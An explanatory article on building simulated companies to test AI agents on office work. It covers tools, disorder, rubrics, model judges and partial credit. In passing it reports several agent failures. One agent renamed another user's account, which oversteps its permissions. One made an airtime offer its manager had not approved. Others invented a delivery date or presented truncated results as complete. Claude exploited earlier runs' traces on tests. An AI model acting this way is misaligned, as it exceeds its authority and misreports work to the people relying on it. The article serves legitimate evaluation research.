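# Testing AI agents on simulated office work, and the order of capabilities needed to trust them

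## What it means to test an agent on office work

Companies now give AI agents office work such as answering customers, correcting orders, keeping schedules and passing messages between departments. An agent here is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools over many steps. A tool can be anything from a search of the order database to the function that pays out a refund. Before handing over a job, a company has to decide whether the agent may do it alone, only with a person's approval, or not at all. The usual way to find out is to test the agent first in a simulated company, an isolated copy of a workplace with invented customers, records, colleagues and rules.

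The decision has finer settings than those three. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, separates what an agent can access from how much it decides for itself. An agent that can only read the order records may misinform a manager, and with write access it may also damage the records. A person may approve every action, only significant ones such as a payment, or only critical ones such as deleting a database, or may just watch and audit afterwards. A trial therefore has to test an agent for a particular job with particular permissions, because whether it is good in general is too vague to test.

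### The parts of an agent

The word "agent" has no agreed meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) gives two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Anthropic's definition is more useful for testing because it describes behavior a tester can observe. Under that definition, a program that always looks up an order and then fills in the same form letter would not count as an agent, however useful it was.

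A language model by itself only produces text and cannot open a database. Software called a scaffold, or harness, connects it to other systems. At each step, the scaffold sends the model its instructions, the available tools and everything that has happened so far. The model then writes either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The scaffold forwards each tool call to the right system and returns the result to the model, which writes the next step. A common format for these requests is the Model Context Protocol, a published standard under which the software first gets a list of tools from a server and then sends calls to that server.

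Each tool comes with a short description of what it accepts. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) includes the description of a customer search tool, which accepts a name, an email address, a loyalty tier (standard, gold or platinum) and a limit on the number of results, set to ten by default. The model has to work out from this description how to turn a person's request into arguments.

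Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and the scaffold together, which is easy to forget when a supplier quotes a model's score. If a company tries a model in one scaffold and deploys it in another, it has not tested the agent it is deploying.

### One request, from question to answer

A manager at an online shop asks how many refunds there were in July 2025. The data company Surge AI first published this question as an example of a very simple task in Corecraft, its simulated retailer of computer parts. The tool, calls and figures below are invented, but the limit of ten results per search comes from Corecraft's order search.

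```
searchRefunds(from="2025-07-01", to="2025-07-31", limit=10)
→ 10 refunds, newest first, the oldest dated 17 July

searchRefunds(from="2025-07-01", to="2025-07-17", limit=10)
→ 10 refunds, one of them already seen, the oldest dated 4 July

searchRefunds(from="2025-07-01", to="2025-07-04", limit=10)
→ 5 refunds, one of them already seen
```

The scaffold starts the run by sending the model a description of its role, the current date, the list of tools and the manager's question. The model chooses the refund search and turns "July 2025" into two dates. The search returns ten records. Nothing in the result indicates that there are more, but the tool never returns more than ten, so a careful agent treats a full page as a warning and searches again, this time up to 17 July, the oldest date it has seen. It includes that day again in case the first search cut off other refunds from it. The third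 search returns fewer than ten records, so there are no more to find. The first search found ten refunds, the second found nine new ones and the third found four more, so the agent answers that there were 23 and the run ends.

The full record of the run is called its trajectory. It includes the instructions, the calls, the results, any reasoning the model wrote, and the answer. Testers keep the trajectory because the answer alone does not show why an agent failed. If the agent had replied "10", the manager could not have told whether it had miscounted, searched the wrong month or stopped after one page, and each of those faults needs a different fix.

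Real models also make the mistake of stopping after one page. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to find all the November orders for one product. The model chose the limit on results itself, received exactly ten orders going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the complete list. On a similar task, Surge AI recorded Claude Opus 4.6 narrowing the dates until a search returned a single order, as the fictitious agent does above. Both models are now well behind the best. On Surge AI's *EnterpriseBench* leaderboard, Opus 4.6 scores 30.8% on Corecraft tasks and the current leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 80.5%.

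### Why one question with one answer is too little

The refund count is almost an exam question, because it has one right answer and the agent changes nothing in the shop by finding it. Most office work isn't like this, so a test made only of such questions would miss much of what goes wrong.

Each step in office work uses what the last one produced. In another Corecraft task, an employee wanted the warranty and return status of a customer's computer. The shop allowed returns within 21 days of delivery, and the date was 1 December. The order was marked "delivered" but had no delivery date. According to Surge AI, Gemini 3 Flash put the delivery on 5 November, apparently by reading a date into the shipment number. It then worked out that the return window had closed on 26 November and drafted an email refusing the return. The parcel had arrived on 13 November, so the customer still had three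 days. Gemini read the policy correctly and made no arithmetic error, so it would have earned most of the points if the steps had been marked as separate questions, but the wrong delivery date would still have lost the customer a refund.

A model that looks nearly perfect on single questions can still fail a long job more often than it finishes it, because small error rates add up over many steps. Suppose a job has 20 steps and a single wrong step spoils it. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of a clean finish is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. At 95% per step, the chance falls to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real agents sometimes notice and repair their errors, and real steps are not independent of one another.

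The agent also changes the records as it works. Mehta and colleagues explain that in Corecraft, processing a return or updating a ticket changes what every later search in the same run will find. The manager could have asked the agent to refund two orders and then report the month's total. If the agent refunded one of them twice, its total could match the records even though the records were wrong. So the tester has to check the company's records after the run as well as the agent's reply. In Anthropic's example, an agent that says it has booked a flight succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database.

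Some mistakes also cannot be undone. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated organisations for a working day. In one task, the agent was a television programming director, and a network broadcast had displaced a local show. The best agent tested correctly updated the listings and told the right departments. But it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot that the sales manager had not yet approved, and the advertiser replied as if the slot were available. The agent later wrote that there was no confirmed date, but the advertiser had already received the offer. In three runs of this task, the same agent passed every check once and made an unapproved offer of airtime twice, though a grader who looked only at the finished schedule could have passed all three runs.

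### Why the trial starts in a simulation

The most obvious reason to test an agent in a simulated company is that it can do damage in a real one. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said publicly that an AI agent had wiped out three months of customer data in nine seconds. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reports that Crane blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others, and that people online mostly blamed Crane. Whoever was at fault, the customer records were live. Small requests can also lead to damage. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that was asked only to renumber some pages and deleted a year of lecture notes along with the syllabus. In a simulated company, the tester can discard the damaged copy and start another.

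Copies also let testers repeat a situation. In a live office, they can't rerun a refund request once the customer has the money. Agents behave differently from run to run, so a single success may be luck. Repeats only help if every run starts from the same clean state, which takes some care. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the history of code changes left by earlier runs. Barres and colleagues also control the clock. Each of the agent's turns takes 30 simulated seconds, whatever the model's speed, and they discard any run in which an event in the day's script doesn't happen as written.

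A simulated office also makes it easier to know the right answer. The builder of the fictitious shop put 23 refunds into it for July. In a real shop, someone would first have to count them by hand and might get it wrong. *AutoBuddy* (2026) extends the idea to harder questions by using code to compute the correct outcome from the rule that governs a situation. In its example, three training runs finish at an AI laboratory that allows comparisons only between runs that used the same data. The agent sees the evidence and its colleagues' requests, but never the computed outcome.

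A simulation cannot show how an agent will handle customers, records and pressures that nobody thought to include. Anthropic warns that automated tests can create false confidence when they do not match real use. Barres and colleagues also cite two studies in which changing only the simulated people changed agents' scores. They quote Garicano's remark that "the task is not the job", since a firm hires a person to do many tasks. Failure in a simulation is therefore stronger evidence than success, provided the task was fair. An agent that cannot count refunds in a simulated shop with tidy records is unlikely to manage in a real shop with untidy ones, whereas success only justifies testing it on something harder.

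### The same company as a training ground

People who build simulated companies often call them RL environments, even when they use them only for tests. RL stands for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and a training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to make the behaviour behind high scores more likely. A simulated company with graded tasks can therefore be used for training as well as testing. For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people in the business. An employee of one start-up told them that requests for training outnumber requests for tests by ten or twenty to one. Office workflows were among the main areas of growth.

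Mehta and colleagues did both with Corecraft. They trained GLM 4.6, a Chinese open-weight model, on 1,000 tasks. For each task the model made 16 attempts, each in its own copy of the company, and a second language model checked every final response against a rubric, an expert's list of criteria. The score was the share of criteria met:

r = (criteria met) ÷ (criteria in the rubric)

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each attempt's score with the scores of other attempts at the same task. An attempt that meets four of five criteria scores 0.8. If the 16 attempts average 0.5, training makes the steps of that attempt more likely. When all 16 score the same, the comparison provides no training signal, so the tasks have to be hard but not impossible.

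After one pass through the tasks, the model fully completed 36.76% of 150 tasks kept out of its training, up from 25.37%. It also gained 7.4 percentage points on a separate test of retail customer service and 6.8 on a test of long jobs across 32 software applications, so at least some of what it learned was not specific to one invented shop. Mehta and colleagues credit the quality and realism of the environment. They may be right, but they trained one model in one environment and did not compare it with a cruder one.

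When a simulated company is used for both training and testing, a model may do well in it partly because it was trained there. Testers need tasks that the model's maker has not trained it on, and a public simulation may have few left.

The tester first builds a simulated company, then writes the tasks, defines what counts as finishing each one, and runs the agent on each task many times. After the runs are scored, someone has to read the trajectories and sort the failures by cause. Ritchie and colleagues offer a testable proposal for this step, which arranges the causes in an ordered series of five capabilities. The tester then checks the simulation against real work and decides how much the agent may do alone.

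## Building the simulated company

The builder starts with the job the company wants to hand over to an AI agent. For customer support in an online shop, the simulation needs a shop, customers with a history, a returns policy and the systems a human clerk would use. Corecraft is a useful example because Mehta and colleagues describe what they put into it and how they chose it.

### The business, its rules and its records

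At the start of each run, Corecraft's agent receives a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before any request. The prompt describes the agent's role and the company's policies, which have to be exact enough to grade. For example, the return window is 21 days, and a customer has to spend $5,000 in twelve months to reach the platinum loyalty tier. If the policy were "look after loyal customers", two graders could disagree about whether the agent had followed it.

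The rules apply to records, which builders of these worlds call entities. Corecraft has more than 2,500 of them in 14 types: customers, orders, products, computer builds, support tickets, service agreements, shipping records, compatibility rules, warranty policies, loyalty tiers, help articles, promotions, stock levels and company policies. Much of the difficulty comes from the links between them. To check whether a customer's broken cooler is still under warranty, the agent goes from the support ticket to the customer, then to the order, then to the product and its warranty terms. If an order lists a product that is missing from the catalogue, the agent faces a problem that the builders didn't intend.

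Mehta and colleagues hold that every record and tool in a simulated company should exist to support varied and difficult tasks. They don't judge the company by its size, which is easy to increase by generating more records, and they prefer a company that supports such tasks to a larger one full of trivial tasks. For example, the fictitious shop has 23 refunds in July, more than one search returns, so the question about them tests whether the agent notices that the page of results is full. If there had been only nine, the first search would have returned them all and the question could not have tested this. With 2,000, the agent would have needed about two hundred searches but no new skill.

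The rule can also make a world too easy, because if the shop contains only what the tasks need, almost anything the agent finds will be relevant. The builder of the refund task should add refunds from the previous July and a few requests that the shop refused, so that a careless search returns some wrong records.

### Tools

Corecraft gives its agent 23 tools through the Model Context Protocol. Some search the records (`searchOrders`, `searchProducts`), some change them (`processReturn`, `updateTicketStatus`), and some run checks, such as checking whether the parts of a computer are compatible (`validateBuildCompatibility`).

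The choice of tools determines much of a task's difficulty. A tool that counted refunds by month would reduce the July question to one call. A missing tool can make a task impossible, which is easy to overlook in a large simulation. Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues (2025) rebuilt another simulated company around code tools in *TheMCPCompany*, and checked by hand that the tools were sufficient for every task.

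Tools can overlap, as they do in real offices. When asked for the price of a computer, Claude Opus 4.6 used one Corecraft tool to add up the prices of the parts. A good clerk would also have used the product search to check whether the shop sold the same machine ready-built for less, but the model never did.

Each tool's description has to be accurate, because the agent has little other information about how the tool works. Corecraft's help-article search looks for the exact string it receives, and its description mentions this. Surge AI recorded Opus 4.6 trying six phrases, including "cooling fan not starting", and finding nothing, although "fan" alone would have brought up the right guide. GPT-5.2 made nine unsuccessful searches about a monitor without trying the monitor's name. This would be a fair test for a company whose own search is equally literal, but the failure matters much less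 for a company with a better search engine.

### Deliberate disorder

Surge AI complains that many simulated workplaces are "too sterile to be useful". In these, the request contains everything the agent needs, the records never change, and the tools never fail. Corecraft has conflicting timestamps, incomplete records, chat messages to search through, and searches that stop at ten results without warning.

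A missing field tests whether the agent notices the gap and looks elsewhere. When an order lacked a delivery date, Gemini 3 Flash invented one, while GPT-5.2 found the date in the shipping record. A silent limit on search results tests whether the agent doubts a convenient result and then looks for a way around the limit. GPT-5.2 was asked which of four motherboards had sold best, and all four searches returned the maximum number of results. It noticed the limit, said the count was impossible and told the employee to ask the catalogue manager. On the same task, Opus 4.6 kept narrowing the dates.

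The builder needs to take more care with conflicting timestamps. Suppose the fictitious shop's order record dates a refund to 31 July, but its payment record dates it to 1 August. The July total depends on which date the company uses. If a policy states that refunds count on the day the money leaves, the agent can work out the answer. Without such a policy, the agent can only guess, and passing the test depends on luck.

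The builder has to make the right answer discoverable somewhere in the simulated company. Barres and colleagues formally require this by recording, for everything they grade, where in the simulated organisation the agent could have learned what to do. Builders can also introduce disorder by accident. In one task from *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), the agent had to report any message about a failing payment system. Some background messages described errors on the checkout page, which a sensible person might also have reported, so the researchers replaced those messages.

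### People, a clock, logs and a reset

In Surge AI's published runs on Corecraft, an employee writes one request and the agent works until it replies, with nobody answering questions along the way. If the real job involves asking people things, the builder needs simulated colleagues, and has to decide what each one knows, what they may approve and when they speak. The task becomes too easy if a colleague volunteers everything, and unfair if a colleague withholds a fact that the agent had no reason to ask about. Barres et al. give the language model that plays a colleague a personality and instructions. They also write rules for what the colleague must do, which the model doesn't see, and use them afterwards to check whether it departed from the script. Colleagues speak first 422 times across the 100 tasks, using fixed wording about a third of the time.

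The simplest clock is a fixed date. In the Corecraft task about the broken workstation, it is always 1 December. If the simulation took the date from the computer it runs on, the customer's return window would expire after a few days and the correct answer would change.

The log should hold the trajectory, the state of the records before and after the run, and any files the agent produced. In preliminary experiments, *CORPGEN* (Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) found that automated judgements agreed with human ones about 90% of the time when they were based on the finished files, but only about 40% of the time when they were based on a trace of the agent's actions. The builder should also keep the logs where the agent cannot read them, because Claude once gained an advantage from the traces of earlier runs.

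Mehta and colleagues reset Corecraft by running it in a fresh container each time. A container is a sealed bundle of software and data that behaves the same on any computer. Resetting is harder when the test includes a service that nobody can copy. For tasks on Azure, Microsoft's real cloud platform, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues wrote scripts that create the necessary resources before each task and remove them afterwards. To check a reset quickly, testers can send the same series of tool calls to two fresh copies and compare the results.

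### Alone or with colleagues

Corecraft mostly uses the simpler options. The agent works alone, on one request, with code tools, in a world that changes only when it acts. This setup makes runs cheap and failures easier to explain, so a first trial should use it too unless the job requires more.

Many jobs require working with colleagues. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) simulates a software start-up in which only colleagues know some of the necessary information. The company uses GitLab for code, ownCloud for documents, Plane for project plans and RocketChat for messages. The agent has its own computer with a browser, a code editor and a terminal for typed commands. All four office programs can run on the tester's own machines, so another team can install the same company and restore its data after each run. If the company relied on a commercial web service instead, the test could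 change whenever the supplier updated the product.

Xu and colleagues chose the work using a US government database of occupations. They estimated each occupation's economic weight by multiplying the number of people in it by their median pay, and left out occupations with a lot of physical work, such as nursing. They settled on a software company because it also employs managers, administrators and finance staff. Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours over two months producing 175 tasks, or roughly 17 hours per task. Writing and checking tasks would probably be a large part of the cost for a company building its own simulation.

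One task is to manage a sprint, a short, planned period of software work. The agent moves unfinished items to the next sprint in Plane and notifies the people responsible in RocketChat. It then copies code from GitLab, runs a script that measures how much of the code the tests cover, puts a report on ownCloud and revises it after feedback from a simulated project manager. In the example run, the agent moved the items, sent the messages and copied the code, but got no further, earning 4 of 8 points. Half of the partial-credit score depends on the share of points earned, and the other half requires finishing the whole task, so the agent scored 0.5 × 4/8 = 0.25.

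At first, the best agent completed 24% of the tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro later completed 30.3% and scored 39.3% with partial credit, averaging 27 steps and about $4 per task. Agents did better at programming than at administrative and financial work. Xu and colleagues suspect that this is partly because so much programming data is public, while companies keep their paperwork private.

These scores are out of date. Maldaner and colleagues and *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) still cited 30% in 2026, but that figure is for a 2025 model and is a poor guide to current ones. On WorkBench, another office test from 2024, the best score rose from 43% that year to 97.7% in 2026, according to *WorkBench Revisited* (2026).

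Simulated colleagues exposed mistakes that a test without them would have missed. In one task, the agent asked a colleague, Alex, who it should introduce itself to next. Alex named Chen Xinyi, and the agent declared the task finished without contacting her. Another agent could not find the right person on RocketChat, so it changed a different user's name to that person's name. Most companies do not let ordinary employees do that. The builder should give the agent the permissions it will have on the job, or the test will include failures that could not happen there.

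The main argument against simulated colleagues is that they can make mistakes that get blamed on the agent. Xu et al. examined the 41 tasks that involved colleagues and found only one run that had gone wrong this way, because of an ambiguous role description. The risk grows as colleagues get more to do. In TheAgentCompany they mostly supply information, as they do in SWE-CoWork, a later simulation of software work. In ORGWorld, another simulation, their lines are prewritten. Barres et al. give colleagues their own goals and authority, which is closer to a real office but means more can go wrong. How closely simulated colleagues resemble real people is a separate problem.

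### Code tools or a screen

An agent can work through code tools, as in Corecraft, or operate the same screens as a person. Screens let a tester use existing software unchanged, and some office programs can't be used any other way. But working through screens adds difficulties that have little to do with the job. In TheAgentCompany, ownCloud showed a welcome message that users had to close. Agents in a scaffold that presented web pages as text often got stuck on this message because they failed to click the "x". Agents in another scaffold, which used images of the page, had less trouble with the message but clicked on the wrong thing more often.

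Esfandiarpoor and colleagues compared agents using code tools with agents using a text browser on TheAgentCompany's tasks. With tools hand-picked for each task, the agents using code tools scored 13.79 percentage points higher on average and cost 54% less per task. Hand-picking makes the test too easy, because choosing the right tool is part of the work. When agents had to search for their tools among more than 18,000, the advantage shrank to 5.39 points, although GPT-5 did almost as well as with the hand-picked tools. On the hardest tasks in Azure, which supplied most of the 18,000 tools, even the best models of 2025 failed almost completely.

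The tester should give the agent the same software and tools it will use at work. If the agent will click through an old accounting program, the test should include that program, with its pop-ups. If the company plans to build code tools for the agent instead, it should test the agent with those tools, because failures at clicking through a program would be irrelevant.

### A fixed world or one where events arrive

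In a fixed world, nothing changes unless the agent changes it. The builder can work out the right answer in advance, and a slow computer does not affect the result. But such a world cannot be used to test whether an agent notices that an order has changed since it last looked, or whether it can wait until the right time to act.

SentinelBench tests whether agents can wait for an event and then act on it. Maldaner and colleagues built ten imitation web applications, including an email program and a calendar, and wrote 100 tasks, such as applying for a job if a suitable one appears. A script triggers events over ten minutes. In 20 of the tasks the awaited event never happens, because otherwise an agent could pass many tasks by announcing success shortly before the end. GPT-5.4 completed 68 tasks when it could only pause for a set time, and 75 when it had a tool that monitored the page for changes.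 When the tasks took up to 40 minutes, it completed 56 with the simple pause and 69 with the monitoring tool, and the median cost per task fell from $4.65 to $0.48 with the tool. A tester who gave the model only the simple pause would therefore have underrated it.

A simulation that changes while the agent works needs a clock that times agents fairly. SentinelBench runs in real time, so a slow connection to the model lengthens the agent's measured reaction time. Maldaner and colleagues start the clock only when the agent opens the first page, so a slow start doesn't count against it. Barres and colleagues' test advances the clock by 30 simulated seconds per turn, which removes the problem, but an agent then gains nothing by being fast. Gaia2, a test with simulated phone applications, skips ahead to the next event whenever the agent waits. This saves hours but is difficult with a real browser,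 which needs the actual time to check security certificates and display labels such as "posted 5 minutes ago".

The timing of events can also make test results misleading. SentinelBench schedules the events an agent waits for at random, so the agent gains nothing from knowing that, say, most invoices arrive on Monday morning. A company that wants to test whether an agent can use such patterns should take the timings from its own records.

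### One task or many

Most tests give the agent a single task and a clean start, so it is clear which task each failure came from. These conditions are also easier than those in an office, where several jobs are half finished at any moment and a new one can change the order in which the others should be done.

For CORPGEN, Jaye and colleagues tested the effect of load by combining up to 46 office tasks in one session. The completion rate of one screen-operating agent fell from 16.7% with about 12 tasks to 8.7% with all 46, and two other agents also did worse. They give four causes: the model's working memory fills up, details of one task leak into another, tasks depend on each other, and the agent has to keep deciding what to do next. This explanation is plausible, but the percentages correspond to only about two tasks out of 12 and four out of 46, and the experiment did not measure the four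 causes separately. Sessions were also limited to six hours, or less than eight minutes per task at full load, which could penalise an agent that was merely slow.

YC-Bench has the agent run a start-up for a simulated year. The agent starts with $200,000, chooses contracts, assigns eight employees and moves the clock forward itself. About a third of the clients secretly add work after the agent accepts a contract, so it will almost certainly miss the deadline. This is a fair test, because the agent can look up its successes and failures with each client. But it sees only its last 20 turns and a notepad, so it has to write down which clients to avoid. Each of 12 models ran the company three times. Three averaged more than $1 million at the end, led by Claude Opus 4.6 with $1.27 million, while seven finished with less than they started with.

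In other respects YC-Bench is easier than a real business. The agent can look up the exact size of every job and the exact speed of every employee, and it never has to hire anyone. The benchmark's instructions may also be unfair. They tell every agent to run several tasks at once when possible, although an employee who works on two tasks does each at half speed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which went bankrupt in two of its three runs, wrote itself a rule to take one task at a time and then accepted four on the next turn. The YC-Bench paper describes this as a failure to act on its own reasoning, but the model was also following the instruction to run several tasks at once.

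## Writing tasks and deciding what counts as finished

Each task in a simulated company has a brief, which is the request the agent reads, and a starting state, which is the records as they stand when the run begins. It also has a solution that a person has checked and a rubric listing the criteria a finished task must meet. The agent never sees the solution or the rubric.

People who do the job should write the tasks, because they know what customers ask for and what a good answer contains. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of professional work, teams of professionals took roles such as partner and associate, spent 5 to 10 days delivering a whole project, and then wrote tasks from its files. A company with less time can start from a closed support ticket, which already has a request, the records the clerk used and an outcome.

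### From a support request to a task

In a Corecraft request published by Ritchie and colleagues, an employee reports that a customer's order for a gaming computer is producing compatibility warnings. The order contains a ZentriCore Storm 6600X processor, a SkyForge B550M Micro motherboard (the board that connects the parts) and 32 GB of HyperVolt DDR5-5600 memory. The employee wants to know what is wrong and what the cheapest fix would be. The catalogue details, prices, policy and criteria below are invented to show how an author could turn this request into a task.

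Suppose the processor in an order needs a newer socket than the motherboard has, and the motherboard only takes DDR4, an older type of memory than the one ordered. The processor and the memory would work together, so the motherboard is the part to replace. The processor costs $230, the motherboard $110 and the memory $120, for a total of $460. The shop sells two motherboards that would fit, one for $135 that is out of stock and one for $150 that is available. Replacing the motherboard therefore adds $40 to the order.

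The author now solves the task by hand with the agent's tools and finds that the customer could also keep the motherboard and take an older processor for $190 and older memory for $80. The order would then cost only $380, but the computer would be slower. The employee probably doesn't mean this option, though "cheapest" could include it. The author can reword the brief or add a policy that a replacement must not be slower than the original part. With the policy, the $150 motherboard is the only right answer, and the agent can find out why. Without it, two agents could give different sensible answers and the grader would fail one of them.

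The author also has to work out what the employee wants done. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) have rubric writers read several models' answers and restate the user's intent before writing any criteria. In one of their examples, someone asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A rubric based on the literal request would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary. In the compatibility task, the employee asked for a suggestion, so the agent should not change the order.

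| No. | Illustrative criterion | Where the grader looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reply states that the processor does not fit the motherboard's socket | Reply |
| 2 | The reply states that the motherboard cannot use DDR5 memory | Reply |
| 3 | The reply states that the customer can keep the processor and the memory | Reply |
| 4 | The reply recommends the $150 motherboard | Reply |
| 5 | The reply gives the extra cost as $40 | Reply |
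| 6 | The reply gives the new total as $500 | Reply |
| 7 | The reply does not claim that the agent has changed the order | Reply |
| 8 | The order still lists the original three parts | Order record |
| 9 | The agent has sent the customer nothing | Message log |
| 10 | No other record has changed | Records before and after |

The criteria include the correct answers. If criterion 5 only required "the correct extra cost", the grader would have to work out the cost itself and might get it wrong. Each criterion should also be the smallest meaningful unit. If the author split criterion 4 into naming a motherboard, giving its price and mentioning its stock level, an agent that recommended an incompatible motherboard could meet all three.

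Some criteria cover things that nobody asked for. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It did not mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through or dragged on. A tax adviser would be expected to raise this, so a criterion for it is fair. An unstated requirement is unfair if neither the records nor ordinary professional knowledge would lead the agent to it.

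Language models can draft rubrics much faster than experts, but Mehta, Panavas and colleagues cite a comparison in which human-written rubrics were about 27 percentage points more accurate than model-written ones when the same judge applied both. In their own project, a second expert reviewed each task, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements.

Authors often adjust tasks until the best models fail many of them, which makes differences between models easier to see. A company that wants to know how often an agent would fail at its own support desk should instead sample tasks in roughly the proportions in which customers send them, and score any especially hard tasks separately.

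### Inspecting the records

For work that changes something, the grader should compare the records after the run with those the task's author expected. In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a travel support agent reports that it has added a request for a quiet room to a hotel booking, but the field for special requests is still empty.

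The agent can also do too much. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems on 555 tasks involving customer records at invented businesses. In one run, the agent put the same $15.50 purchase through twice. The run passed the checks on the agent's reply and on which actions it took and in what order. The mistake showed only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155. Across the 16 systems, 650 runs passed the check on the reply but failed the task, about one in ten of the runs in which the reply was checked.

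Records are of little use for grading an explanation. In the compatibility task, every record stays the same whether the agent does the task perfectly or does nothing.

### A model as judge

A person can check the replies from fifty runs against each criterion, but this becomes expensive for thousands, so most testers use a model judge, a second language model that receives the reply and the criteria. Xu and colleagues use a model judge in 51 of TheAgentCompany's 175 tasks, and only when a keyword search has not determined whether the reply meets the criterion.

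Banerjee and colleagues give the judge only the user's instruction, the criteria for the reply and the agent's visible replies. Ordinary code checks the records and the tool calls, and the judge cannot overrule it, so a persuasive reply cannot make up for a missing transaction. A judge that reads only the final response, as in Corecraft's training runs, cannot detect that the agent changed an order without mentioning it, so criteria 8 to 10 need code.

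Judges also misread replies. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues cite an experiment that measured judges' agreement with human graders using the F1 score, which counts both false passes and false failures and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. An ordinary model judge scored 0.515, and a judge trained for the purpose scored 0.728. The experiment used a test of following written instructions, where many criteria are matters of taste. A judge should do better on a factual criterion such as "gives the extra cost as $40", but the tester still has to measure how often it agrees with human graders.

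### Checkpoints and partial credit

A long task can be divided into checkpoints, each worth some points. In one of TheAgentCompany's finance tasks, the agent fills in part of an American tax form. It earns five points if all 16 answers are right and three for asking the correct finance director about two ambiguous questions. An agent that guessed those two answers correctly would still miss the three points, which is sensible because it might guess wrong next time.

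Written as a formula, TheAgentCompany's partial-credit score is:

S = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × F

F is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns 2 out of 4 points scores 0.5 × 2/4 + 0 = 0.25. It scores 0.375 with 3 points and 1 with all 4, a large jump that rewards finishing.

This formula is easy to misread. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, is rebuilding TheAgentCompany for its own testing software. Its documentation lists a published run that earned 7 of 8 points and scored 0.44. That score is correct, since 0.5 × 7/8 is 0.4375, but a note suggests that it is an error and should be at least 0.75. In the same table, a run in the institute's own version earned 6 of 8 points and scored 0.75, because that version reports the plain share of points. Comparing the two scores directly would therefore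 make the worse run look better.

Partial credit helps a developer see how far the agent got and whether a new version gets further. It is less useful to a manager, because an agent can do most of the work and still cause a mistake. For example, if it finds the right motherboard but gives the wrong price, the employee may quote that price to the customer.

### Bans on side effects

Criteria 7 to 10 in the illustrative rubric are bans. Banerjee and colleagues use three kinds, which forbid an agent to call a certain tool, use another customer's details in a call, or change certain records. They count an attempt to use a forbidden tool as a violation even if the tool refuses.

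The task writer can list the records that must stay the same, or check all the records and allow only the expected changes. Banerjee and colleagues list protected records, and acknowledge that some other tests protect unrelated records more broadly. Checking all the records is safer because the task writer cannot predict every wrong change.

An agent can respect every ban by doing nothing. In the compatibility task, an empty reply meets criteria 7 to 10 and would score 40% if the criteria were averaged. On the 165 tasks with bans in CRM-Agent-Bench, agents respected every ban in 91.2% of runs but completed the whole task in only 66.8%, so most failed runs broke no ban. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues give a scoring formula that could avoid rewarding inactivity by treating some criteria as penalties, so that breaking a ban lowers the score but respecting it earns nothing. In the training they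 report on written instructions, every criterion was an ordinary requirement, not a penalty.

### Why a high average can hide many unfinished tasks

Suppose an agent meets each of the ten criteria in 95% of runs, so its average score is 95%. If the criteria are independent, errors compound as they do over the steps of a long job, and the agent meets all ten in about 60% of runs (0.95¹⁰). An employee who relied on this agent would find something wrong in about two out of five answers.

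Real criteria depend on one another. An agent that picks the wrong motherboard will probably get the extra cost and the total wrong too, so its failures cluster in the same runs. An agent that averages 95% over ten criteria could fully complete anywhere from 50% of runs, if each failure fell in a different run, to 95%, if all its failures fell in the same 5% of runs. A tester therefore has to report both the average and the full completion rate.

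*Leading AI agents fully complete fewer than a third of sales tasks* (2026) announced Revenue Bench, a test of sales work from Rox, a company that builds sales agents. The agent receives an informal request along with messages, company policies and a customer database that changes during the task. EconoTimes' *Rox’s Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026) reports that most leading models averaged about 85% to 91% over the 36 tasks, but fully completed only about 30% of them. Ten of the 49 models never completed a task. Models did well at forecasting and preparing for meetings, but badly at judging which deals were likely to close and at handling approvals.

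A material mistake on Revenue Bench, such as quoting the wrong price or exposing confidential information, reduces the task's score to zero. Such mistakes can account for only a minority of the incomplete tasks, because a model that averages 85% can have scored zero on at most 15% of tasks, and about 70% were incomplete. The rest must have fallen short in smaller ways. Whether those shortfalls would matter to a sales manager depends on what Rox's criteria require. Rox also has a commercial interest in showing that general models are not enough.

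Requiring full completion can also be too strict. If the task author adds a criterion about the format of a price, an otherwise perfect answer can fail because of it. A reasonable rule is to require only the criteria that a manager would send the work back for missing, and to record the rest separately.

### Two Corecraft scores that cannot be compared

In February 2026, Mehta and colleagues published scores for 17 combinations of model and setting on Corecraft. A task counted only if the agent met every criterion. These are the top six results:

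| Model and setting | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning effort | 30.8% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 29.7% |
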